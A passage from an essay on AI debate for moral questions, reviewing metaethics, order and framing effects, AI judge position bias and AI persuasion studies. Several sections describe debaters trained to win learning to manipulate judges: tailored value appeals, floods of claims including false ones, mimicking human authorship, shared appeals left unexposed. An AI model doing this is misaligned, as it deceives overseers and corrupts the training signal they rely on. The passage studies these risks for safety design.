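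In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) apply such arguments to AI. They compare learning where your values came from to learning that somebody gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it. If all human values were like this, developers couldn't reasonably guess which values to give an AI system. Telling it to follow the true moral theory wouldn't help, because choosing that instruction also requires a value judgment.

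Dale and Saad think arguments against all values at once are probably the least plausible kind. Narrower arguments are more useful, and debaters could use them to win. For example, a debater might argue that people care little about hens because of the same tribal tendencies that make them favour their own group. The judge might reasonably give that indifference less weight. But Dale and Saad warn that an AI system could take this reasoning too far and stop valuing friends and family, because valuing them may come from tribal tendencies too. To decide where the argument should stop, a judge has to rely on moral judgments that are not yet in question.

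Realists have several replies to Street. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, takes a normative claim, such as that pain is usually bad, and argues that realism can meet the challenge whether the claim is true or false. If it is true, evolution pushed people towards a true belief, because animals that dislike pain avoid injury. If it is false, human values probably are badly mistaken, and a realist can accept that. This may rescue realism, but someone relying on a debate would still need to know which case they were in.

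The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply, that the argument proves too much. If it undermines realism about what people have reason to do, it also undermines realism about what they have reason to believe, but it seems absurd that the force of evidence depends on anyone's attitudes. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a newer kind of realism that does without a tracking relation, though *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that it faces a different version of the dilemma.

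Even if one of these replies succeeds, it doesn't provide a way to measure how reliable a judge's moral judgments are. A realist may be entitled to trust some of those judgments without proof, as people trust their memories. But running more debates with the same kind of judge would add little justification for that trust.

### If the truth depends on an idealized judge

The evolutionary origins of moral beliefs can be a problem for anti-realists too. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong but would drop the belief on learning about its evolutionary origins. For a constructivist, evidence about those origins is then evidence that the belief is false. Graber's *Medusa's Gaze Reflected* (2012) applies the Darwinian dilemma to anti-realist theories in general.

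Constructivists and ideal-observer theorists also have to say which conditions of reflection set the standard. They can't choose the conditions by checking which ones lead to the right answer, because the conditions define the right answer.

Suppose a judge wants to learn everything relevant about caged hens. The judge could read the studies, spend a month working in the sheds, or spend that month with a family who would have to give up eggs if the price rose. Each path might eventually teach the judge the same facts, but the judge could end up caring about different things. Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995 for theories on which a person's good is what they would want if they were fully informed. To know what living one kind of life is like, a person may need traits that would prevent them from appreciating another kind, so perhaps nobody could be fully informed in the way these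 theories require.

It is hard to single out one way of reflecting as correct. Full information isn't enough, because a judge who knew every fact would still have to decide how much cheaper eggs matter compared with a hen's pain. Judges could choose how to reflect, but they may be as torn about that as they are about hens. A judge might want both to reflect calmly and to never stop caring about animals, then discover that calm reflection would end the caring. It isn't obvious why the wish for calm should win. Using whatever method the judge would choose after ideal reflection is circular, and it wouldn't rule out much. Even indoctrination could pass this test, since it can convince people that it showed them the truth.

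One answer is that many ways of reflecting might lead a judge to similar conclusions. Even if they didn't, they could agree in ruling some things out. It is hard to think of a reasonable process that would lead an ordinary judge to approve of hurting hens for fun. Similarly, "bald" has no precise boundary, but some people are clearly bald. Another answer is to treat the different idealized versions of a judge as advisers and let the judge decide which to listen to. That seems sensible, but it means giving up the idea that a debate uncovers an answer the judge's values had already determined.

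Critics also ask why someone who thinks value depends on attitudes should care about idealized attitudes instead of actual ones. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that such theories do require idealization, but not the kind most of their supporters have in mind.

*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an online essay, suggests treating convergence as a question for psychology. The question is whether a series of arguments, each acceptable to everyone, could bring them all to the same moral view, and whether a different series, just as acceptable, would have brought them to another. Realists and anti-realists could agree on the results and still disagree about whether the shared view was true.

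A debate that convinced everyone would show only that one such series exists. To look for others, researchers could ask skilled debaters to lead similar groups of judges to opposite conclusions. If the debaters succeeded without lies or tricks, a constructivist would have to explain why either conclusion was what the judges "really" thought.

### What agreement between judges is worth

Suppose ten judges watch separate debates about the cages and all conclude that the cages are wrong. Assume for now that there is a right answer, that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and that each judge has a 60% chance of being right. If the judges' errors are independent, the odds that their shared conclusion is right are (0.6 ÷ 0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%.

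Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten opinions come from a common source and are worth no more than one. The probability that the judges are right falls to about 62%, barely more than for a single judge. It falls this far because ten independent judges this unreliable would almost never be unanimous, so their agreement mostly suggests that they share a source.

The 60% is also a guess, since there is no answer key to check the judges against. If they were right less often than chance, their agreement would be evidence for the opposite answer.

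Evolution is one possible common source. Street's explanation and the tracking account both predict that people everywhere will think they owe more to their own children, so finding that they do doesn't help decide between the two. AI judges may also agree because developers trained them on similar text and rewarded similar answers. Agreement is better evidence when the judges come from different backgrounds and reach a conclusion that no one would have expected from their interests or training. Developers could test for the effects of training by removing an idea from the training data and seeing whether the verdict changed. This would be difficult because the same idea can be scattered through the data in many forms, as Dale and Saad point out in discussing debunking arguments.

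For a constructivist or relativist, some of what a realist calls shared bias is part of the standard for a right answer. If all human judges would still favour their own children after reflection, they may not be making a mistake. But when AI judges agree because of similar training, their agreement can't be defended this way unless their attitudes reflect those of the people whose values are supposed to count.

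### Extending human concepts to new cases

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses a related problem in an essay on AI systems that do "human-like philosophy". AI systems will have to apply human concepts to situations nobody had considered before. In ethics there may be no objectively correct way to do this. People who ask whether pigs may be used in medical experiments could extend their existing moral practices in more than one direction. They may still want an AI system to extend those practices as they would themselves, even if their way of doing so depends on quirks of human psychology and they can't describe it. People may also differ in how they would do this, so developers would have to decide whose way to follow.

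Carlsmith expects advanced AI systems to be able to reason like this and worries more about whether they will. Training them to do so may be especially hard in ethics, where even a consensus isn't the same as ground truth.

Debate could help if one debater noticed that the other was stretching a concept in a way the judge would reject, but not if both took the same stretch for granted. One of Carlsmith's main examples is manipulation, because people will be working with AI systems that could manipulate them long before anyone has settled what counts as manipulation in unfamiliar cases. Debate depends on this concept too, because judges can't penalize a manipulative argument unless they recognize it as manipulative, and debaters with superhuman skills may invent new kinds of argument.

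Carlsmith doesn't think AI systems have to get all of philosophy right. People make philosophical mistakes constantly and usually recover from them, and an AI system that is unsure can often ask. An AI system also doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives.

### What each view allows a user to conclude

Suppose debates about the cages keep leading to the verdict that they are wrong, even after researchers change the debaters, the judges and the order of the arguments. A realist would still need a further reason to trust the judges' basic moral judgments before concluding that the cages are probably wrong. On an ideal-observer view, the verdict is evidence of what an ideal observer would say, as long as the debates removed most of the judges' ignorance and partiality.

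A constructivist can treat the verdict as an estimate of what these judges would think after more reflection, and apply it to other people only if they would reach the same conclusion after reflecting. A relativist can conclude that the cages are wrong by the judges' standards. A legislature whose voters share those standards could reasonably act on that conclusion, but it would give a country with different standards no reason to do the same. An error theorist can conclude that people like these judges would probably support a ban, but not that the cages are wrong.

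Someone who doesn't know which of these views is correct can still conclude that the debaters didn't find an argument that would reliably change these judges' minds, despite having a strong incentive to look for one.

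## Do the order and wording of arguments decide the outcome?

A judge who decides after a debate that it is wrong to cage hens might have decided the opposite if the other debater had spoken first. The verdict would then be path dependent, meaning that it depended on how the same arguments were ordered or worded.

A simple model shows how speaking order could decide the outcome. The judge's opinion is a number from 0 to 100. Debater A argues that the cages are wrong, a position at 100, and B argues that they are acceptable, a position at 0. The judge starts at 50, and each speech moves them 40% of the way from their current opinion towards the speaker's position. If A speaks first, the judge goes up to 70 and then down to 42, so B wins. If B speaks first and the speeches are the same, the judge goes down to 30 and then up to 58, so A wins. Averaging the two results gives 50, which is where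 the judge started and favours neither debater.

Researchers could look up whether caged hens break more bones than free ones and see which of the two verdicts was wrong. Over many such questions, they could learn which order misled judges more often. When the question is whether the cages are wrong, a moral realist can still say that one verdict is mistaken, but nobody can check which. A constructivist has a harder problem, because they define the right answer as the one people would reach on reflection. People also reflect on arguments in some order, and there may be no reason to treat one order as the standard.

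A judge who treated the speeches as independent evidence, each multiplying the odds by a fixed amount, would reach the same conclusion in either order. Even in the 40% model, order changes the verdict only for judges who start between about 28 and 72. But if each debater speaks twice in that model, the last speaker wins even if the judge began completely certain of the opposite view.

### Experiments on people's moral judgments

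The best-known wording effect comes from a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In their problem, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government adopts one of two programmes. Some people read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read an equivalent description, in which 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that 72% chose the first programme when the description gave the number of people saved, compared with 22% when it gave the number who would die.

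In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers about as much as other people. They then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), which tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

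Every participant judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to flip a switch that would send the boxcar down a side track, where it would kill one person. The other was to push a hiker into its path or, in another version, to drop someone there through a trapdoor. Among those who got the push version, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad if they saw the switch first, compared with 45% if they saw the push first. Most of this difference came from changed ratings of the switch. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated flipping it 3.2 on average (slightly good) if they saw it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) if they saw it second.

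It is hard to say which of these ratings is biased. People who had just condemned the push may have rated flipping the switch lower only to seem consistent. Or judging the push first may have made them notice that flipping the switch also kills someone, in which case the lower rating reflects something they learned.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect on each case, including how they would respond if it were described differently, and made them wait at least 15 seconds. These participants took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds on the first dilemma instead of 49, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also not detectably smaller among specialists in ethics. Wording also swayed philosophers on a version of the disease problem, with 79% choosing the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths and 32% when they were described in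 terms of people saved.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt the philosopher's usual defence, which is that the wordings aren't really equivalent because "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. One reason is that people who knew about such problems should have realized the numbers were exact. A better reason for hope is that 98 seconds is not much time for reflection, and nobody was arguing with the participants. In a debate, the side hurt by talk of lives saved has good reason to restate the same figures as deaths. When participants then saw a similar problem with the opposite wording, their choices did move closer to an even split, though they may just have been sticking to their first answers.

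The order of the dilemmas may also affect people's principles, though the one result suggesting this didn't replicate. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw the switch first agreed that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw it second. In 2015, the figures were 59% and 62%. Such an effect would be a problem for reflective equilibrium, which uses principles to correct judgments about cases.

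McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that tested whether describing the same outcomes positively or negatively changes moral judgments. In experiments that gave the two wordings to different people, the average effect was half a standard deviation. It fell to 0.22 standard deviations after a correction for small studies that probably went unpublished because they found little. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would turn an even split into about 59 to 41. The effect varied a lot between experiments, but it was about as large when no lives were at stake as when lives were.

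### How many judgments would stay the same

Even so, most moral judgments may stay the same when the order or wording changes. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) discusses an experiment about a man who lies to sell a defective car. Among people who read about selling to a stranger first, 88% judged lying to a friend worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton infers that a randomly chosen person had a 78% chance of giving the same answer in either order. Across 30 such effects, that chance averaged about 80%.

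Ordinary moral judgments may be even more stable, since many of these experiments used strange dilemmas on which people had no firm opinion. Demaree-Cotton cites evidence from outside ethics that wording matters less when people have strong attitudes, as they often do about abortion. This fits the 40% model, where the order of arguments doesn't change the verdict of a judge who starts at 80.

McDonald and colleagues object to the calculation because a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answers. If a new order moved 30% of people from yes to no and 8% from no to yes, the groups would differ by 22 points, but 38% of people would have changed. The 80% is therefore closer to an upper bound than to an estimate. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) also argue that researchers have to show the same people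 both versions. The two did so and found stronger evidence that some moral judgments are unreliable.

Testing the same people twice creates another difficulty, because people often change their moral judgments when asked the same questions again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people rated six dilemmas and then rated them again about a week later in the same order, with only the characters' names changed. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. If a researcher reversed the order of a debate and 14% of judges changed sides a week later, the cause might therefore be ordinary inconsistency rather than the new order.

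If 80% is roughly right, whether it is good enough depends on how divided the judges are. A shift from 85% support to 65% keeps the same majority, but a shift from 60% to 40% reverses it. People are most likely to want a debate on questions where judges are closely divided. A debate also contains many choices of wording. Demaree-Cotton raises the worry that several effects could add up, and notes that nobody had studied this. If three effects each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judge's answer, the judge would be unaffected by all three only 51% of the time. The two sides' wordings might cancel out, but not necessarily if one debater is better at choosing words.

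*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that different wordings change the strength of people's moral intuitions, even if the intuitions themselves stay the same. For the judge of the helmet law, a small drop in the weight on welfare, from 0.65 to 0.55, would reverse the verdict, although the judge would still care more about welfare than about liberty.

The wording of the question put to the judge may also affect the verdict. *Wording effects in moral judgments* found that people were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Some of this difference is reasonable because the words don't mean quite the same thing, but whoever writes the judge's instructions still has to choose one of them.

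### AI judges

Language models have a cruder form of the problem, in which a judge favours an answer because of its place in the prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small, older models on 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer on 21 of them. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, a number that could be due to chance. But the paper also tested each question separately and reported significant position bias on 24 of the 29 for both models. GPT-4.1-mini must have leaned towards the first answer on some questions and away from it on others, so its biases largely cancelled out in the total.

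Other estimates of position bias vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it as high as 10 to 15 percentage points. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked sets of five answers 15,000 times, and an answer's chance of coming first ranged only from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% if position had no effect. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. That would make it a problem for debates on value questions, where two skilled debaters will often leave the judge with a close choice.

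Scoring each answer separately doesn't remove the effect of order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six models that scored answers against a written list of possible ratings. Changing only the order of that list changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Unlike a person, an AI judge can compare the same two answers in both orders, as many times as researchers like, with no memory of the earlier comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends accepting the verdict if it is the same in both orders and recording a tie if it isn't. A more elaborate method, *DIAL* (2026), estimates the order effect separately, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the AI judges closer to people's preferences. This helps with an AI judge's bias toward the first answer, but any order effects in the human comparisons could remain.

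### Which safeguards detect path dependence

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that speaking first or second could be a significant advantage, and in some moral debates the second speaker does seem to have one. They noted that developers could measure this, presumably by counting how often each side wins. But a count over many debates can miss effects that run in opposite directions on different questions, as with GPT-4.1-mini. They also proposed three ways to make debate fairer, but none is designed to show whether a particular verdict depended on the order.

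Debaters could make their statements simultaneously, so that neither can tailor a statement to one the other has just made. The judge would still have to read one statement before the other. Developers could randomize which comes first, but that would only give each side the advantage equally often. Comparing the options side by side can also affect the judgment. In six studies that Sager co-wrote, with 719 participants in total, people who judged two acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. People who compared the two acts side by side thought the indirect killing was worse.

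Another proposal is to hold two debates, with each debater going first in one of them, and have one person decide who did better overall. This balances the debaters' chances, but the judge hears a longer sequence of speeches. In the 40% model, a judge who hears A, B, B, A ends at about 55, while one who hears the debates in reverse order ends at about 45. It would be better to give the debates to different judges and compare the verdicts. That could reveal path dependence, but the debaters would also say different things in each debate, so a better argument might explain a reversal. To isolate the effect of order, researchers could show both groups of judges the same opening statements in different orders.

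The last is a handicap, like the 6.5 points that the second player receives in Go. In the model, giving 8 points to whoever speaks first would bring both orders to exactly 50. But developers would already have to know the size of the advantage, and Irving and colleagues were unsure how to get judges to give the fine-grained scores that a handicap requires. A single handicap also couldn't fit judges or questions with different order effects.

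Their other safeguard does detect one kind of path dependence. They suggested asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, because debate isn't working if every new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of the debate. The table shows what this check would find for two judges who both start at 50. One always moves 40% of the way towards the speaker's side. The other moves 40% of the way after the first speech, 20% after the second, 10% after the third, and keeps halving from there.

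| Judge | First speaker | Opinion after each of six speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves 40% | A | 70, 42, 65, 39, 63, 38 |
| Always moves 40% | B | 30, 58, 35, 61, 37, 62 |
| Moves half as much each time | A | 70, 56, 60, 57, 58, 58 |
| Moves half as much each time | B | 30, 44, 40, 43, 42, 42 |

The check detects the judge who always moves 40%, because that judge's opinion is still swinging by about 25 points after six speeches, but it misses the other judge, whose opinion settles on whichever side spoke first. Asking for opinions during the debate might even encourage this settling, since people may want their later answers to match their earlier ones. Only a comparison with judges who heard the speeches in the other order would detect it.

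That comparison would need about 190 human judges per question, 95 for each order, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 60% support to 40%. Researchers could recruit that many for an important public decision or for a sample of training debates, but not for every debate. AI judges could check every debate, though the order of arguments may affect them differently from the people they stand in for.

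If a verdict reverses when the debaters swap order, the obvious response is to record a tie. Developers would lose some of the training signal on the questions that divide judges most, but they would avoid rewarding a debater for its place in the order. A debater that argued the question was too close to call could reasonably claim the win.

None of these safeguards controls the order of points within a speech, which each debater chooses. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that people judge a normally acceptable act more harshly just after considering an unacceptable one, but don't judge an unacceptable act more leniently after considering an acceptable one. If this holds outside the dilemmas that psychologists have tested, a debater who opposes a policy could make it look worse by opening with a similar act that everyone condemns, while its supporter would have no equivalent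 tactic. Swapping the speakers wouldn't help, because the opponent could use the same opening whether they spoke first or second.

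## Can debaters win by appealing to a judge's values and political identity?

A debater can choose which of the judge's values to address, as well as which point to open with. Suppose Alice has to defend the helmet law in front of the second helmet judge, who weights liberty at 0.7 and welfare at 0.3, and who scores free helmets at 7.5 and the law at 4.5. She could try three things.

She could inform the judge, for example by showing that the law would prevent more deaths than the judge thought, but that wouldn't be enough with this judge. Even if the judge gave the law 10 out of 10 for welfare and the free helmets 0, the law would lose by 6.3 to 5.1.

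She could present the law in terms of a value the judge already holds. A rider with a severe brain injury may never again choose where to live or how to spend the day, so a law that prevents such injuries arguably protects freedom. If this argument raised the law's score for liberty from 3 to 7.5, the law would win 7.65 to 7.5.

Or she could try to change the judge's values. If the judge came to put more than 0.6 of the weight on welfare, the law would win even if no scores changed.

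The training signal is the same in all three cases because it records only that Alice won. A debater rewarded only for winning therefore has an incentive to use whichever approach works best on a particular judge. It also has an incentive to appeal to the judge's political identity, for example by mentioning that the judge's party supports helmet laws, and to argue the side the judge already favours if the rules let it choose.

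All three methods can be legitimate. The judge may have overlooked what a brain injury does to a person's freedom, and then Alice's second argument is informative too. People also change their values for good reasons, as Oona did when she gave up part of her view on taxes. One rough test is whether the judge would still accept the argument after learning that Alice had chosen it to suit them and had different arguments for other people. The argument about brain injuries would probably pass this test, but a remark about the judge's party would often fail it.

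### What persuades people when nobody argues the other side

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from studies with a single persuader. The most demanding of these, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems were still more persuasive after the debaters had another eight hours of coaching,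 in which they could see what the AI would have written in their place.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

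In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. But the human persuaders chose their own approach, and the AI systems in these three experiments all had instructions to provide information, so the comparison doesn't show how persuasive an AI system could be by appealing to someone's values.

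An earlier and larger study by Hackenburg and others, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), compared persuasion strategies. It had almost 77,000 participants and 91,000 conversations, according to Science Media Centre Spain. Telling a model to supply as much information as possible worked best. Telling it to recast the issue in terms of the participant's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

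But people who are given a lot of information may not end up better informed. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that the models in the 2025 study became less accurate as the researchers made them more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed unable to notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

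An opponent could expose a false claim in a debate, but probably not 37. This is another reason for word limits, like the 150 words Kenton and colleagues allowed their critic. A short limit removes most of the advantage of making many claims and gives the opponent a realistic chance of answering them all.

Facts also seem to work on people whose political identity is at stake. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the effect on opposition voters in Canada and Poland was about 10 points. Simon (2026) points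 out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that relevant facts and evidence were again what persuaded people. But models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false statements than those arguing for left-wing ones, although both were told to stick to the facts. If that happened in a debate, judges who couldn't spot the falsehoods would get worse information from one side.

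Most of the persuasive effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This suggests that the conversations rarely changed people's deeper values. The fading is less reassuring for training, because a debate judge gives the verdict straight away, so training rewards the debater for an opinion the judge may not hold months later.

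### Appeals fitted to the judge

The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer have done the best-known work on moral reframing, which means arguing for a position using the audience's moral values instead of the speaker's. In experiments reported in 2015, conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that same-sex couples were proud and patriotic Americans. Liberals became more supportive of military spending after reading that the armed forces help disadvantaged people escape poverty and inequality. Both messages gave readers a reason, so they don't look like tricks. But the readers saw only one message each, and nobody asked them whether patriotism was very relevant to who should be allowed to marry.

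AI systems could in principle tailor their appeals to each judge's values and political identity. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed with it more after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a human who didn't have the information. GPT-4's advantage over humans when it didn't have the information could have been due to chance.

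Later studies have mostly not found such a large benefit. Argyle et al. (2025) found that messages customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Simon reports that tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics had little effect on persuasion in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and others. Perhaps tailoring adds little because most readers can already find something persuasive in a well-supported general argument.

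The models in these studies received a few facts about a stranger, but a debater in training would have much more information about its judges. Self-play would give it thousands of verdicts from the same judges, or from a model that imitates them, and it could learn appeals that nobody would think of from a questionnaire. For example, if a panel tended to side with whoever mentioned small farmers, the debaters would eventually learn to mention them. The personalization studies can't rule this out, because none of them trained a model on the verdicts of the people it was meant to persuade.

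The instruction to the judge also affects which appeals work. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), people rated a model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but their opinions moved more after they talked to a model that disagreed. The second result is partly inevitable, because someone who already agrees has less room to move. A judge who has to say which debater argued better may favour the one whose views sound like their own. Asking the judge how far their opinion moved would remove that advantage, but it would reward debaters for moving the judge as far as possible, even beyond what the evidence justifies.

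### Arguing with a machine

People may also respond differently to an argument because it comes from an AI system. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants believed they were talking either to a chatbot or to another person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and were more open to its position. Many thought an AI system had no real opinion to change, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

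This is a modest argument for debate, because a judge who doesn't bother to object to an AI system can rely on the other debater to object. But that debater chooses its objections to persuade the judge, and they may differ from the ones the judge would have thought of.

Other research suggests that people distrust AI arguments. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), people read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed. They agreed less with the ones they believed a model had written, regardless of who had written them. Yet in some difficult moral cases they preferred the model's justifications. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), 57% of participants chose GPT-4's advice over that of a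 *New York Times* ethics columnist when they had to pick one.

A general distrust of AI should affect two AI debaters equally, but it may do more harm to arguments that people associate with AI. Participants in the moral Turing test tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, possibly because they expected an AI system to favour it. In the health budget debate, the debater defending hip operations would probably have to count years of pain, and could therefore sound more like an AI than an opponent who talked about sick children. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" also influenced how much participants agreed. Debaters trained to win could learn to imitate these signs of a human author, and so win more often without making better arguments.

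AI advice can also change moral judgments directly. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, an early experiment, ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Each participant read advice for only one side, and their judgments tended to follow it. The main analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who had paid enough attention to identify the advice and its source correctly.

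### Whether an opponent cancels the appeal

Political scientists have studied this question for decades under the name "competing frames". A frame presents an issue so that one consideration stands out. For example, a newspaper can describe a hate group's planned rally as a matter of free speech or public safety. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed people different combinations of strong and weak frames.

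A strong frame on its own moved opinion. Equally strong frames on opposite sides largely offset each other, and a strong frame beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often. Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 framing experiments in *Real, but Limited* and found medium-sized effects on attitudes overall, but small ones where frames competed.

These results support debate, but a frame counts as strong if people find it convincing, whether or not it is a good argument. If Alice has a moving appeal to patriotism and Bob has only a sound but dull reply, the experiments suggest that Alice will win.

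Competing arguments also seem to help less when party loyalty is involved. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) gave people competing arguments and varied how polarized the parties appeared to be. In the polarized setting, people relied more on which party endorsed a policy and less on the substance of the arguments. If a debater truthfully says where the judge's party stands, the opponent can only argue that this shouldn't decide the matter. Keeping party names out of the debate might help with kidney allocation, but probably not with abortion, because judges already know where the parties stand on it.

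There is less evidence on persuasion involving two AI systems. A second debater helped in Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, but that opponent could point to evidence, which is harder to do against an appeal to patriotism. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) added a second AI agent to a conversation in which the first was trying to persuade someone. People's attitudes changed more when the second agent accepted the argument first, and when it refused to agree, they changed less than with no second agent. Dissent may therefore protect a judge somewhat even when it isn't especially well argued, but a point both debaters accept could also gain more credibility than it deserves.

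Debate judges are also protected by knowing that each debater is trying to win and which side it is arguing for. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested similar warnings, including one that told people which side the AI had instructions to argue for.

### Appeals that both debaters want to keep

A debater will expose an opponent's dubious appeal only if doing so helps it win. Suppose Alice can raise her chance of winning by 5 percentage points by flattering the judge's patriotism, and Bob can do the same for his side. If Bob explains to the judge that patriotism is irrelevant, both lose their 5 points, and Bob has used one of his statements without improving his chances. If his own appeal were worth only 1 point, exposing the tactic would gain him 4. Debate therefore discourages appeals that help one side more than the other, but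 not those that help both equally.

Shared appeals can do harm even though they cancel out in the verdict, because they can affect which answers the debaters offer. If both debaters know that the judge responds to patriotism, both may propose ways of allocating kidneys that put citizens first, and neither will speak for foreign residents. A judge who hears patriotic appeals in many debates may also come to care more about patriotism, and this may affect the verdict on questions where patriotism favours one side.

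Developers could look for this by asking judges the same value questions before and after a series of debates, with a comparison group that reads neutral summaries of the same facts. A larger shift among the debate judges would show that the debates did more than inform them, which the verdicts alone can't show. It wouldn't prove manipulation, because good arguments can also change people's values.

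### Why so little AI persuasion has appeared outside the laboratory

Some researchers doubt that the experimental results mean much in practice. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, guesses that AI systems' overall persuasive ability lies somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, because election results have many causes. Stronger evidence that the effects were small comes from one campaign that sent voters AI-written text messages and got a response from 1.7% of them.

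A field experiment supports the sceptics more directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 people who had already used it for a month to groups. In one group, the chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

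The covert version failed largely because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of people in that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But a subtle slant can work if people are paying attention to the subject. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured it, and opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations.

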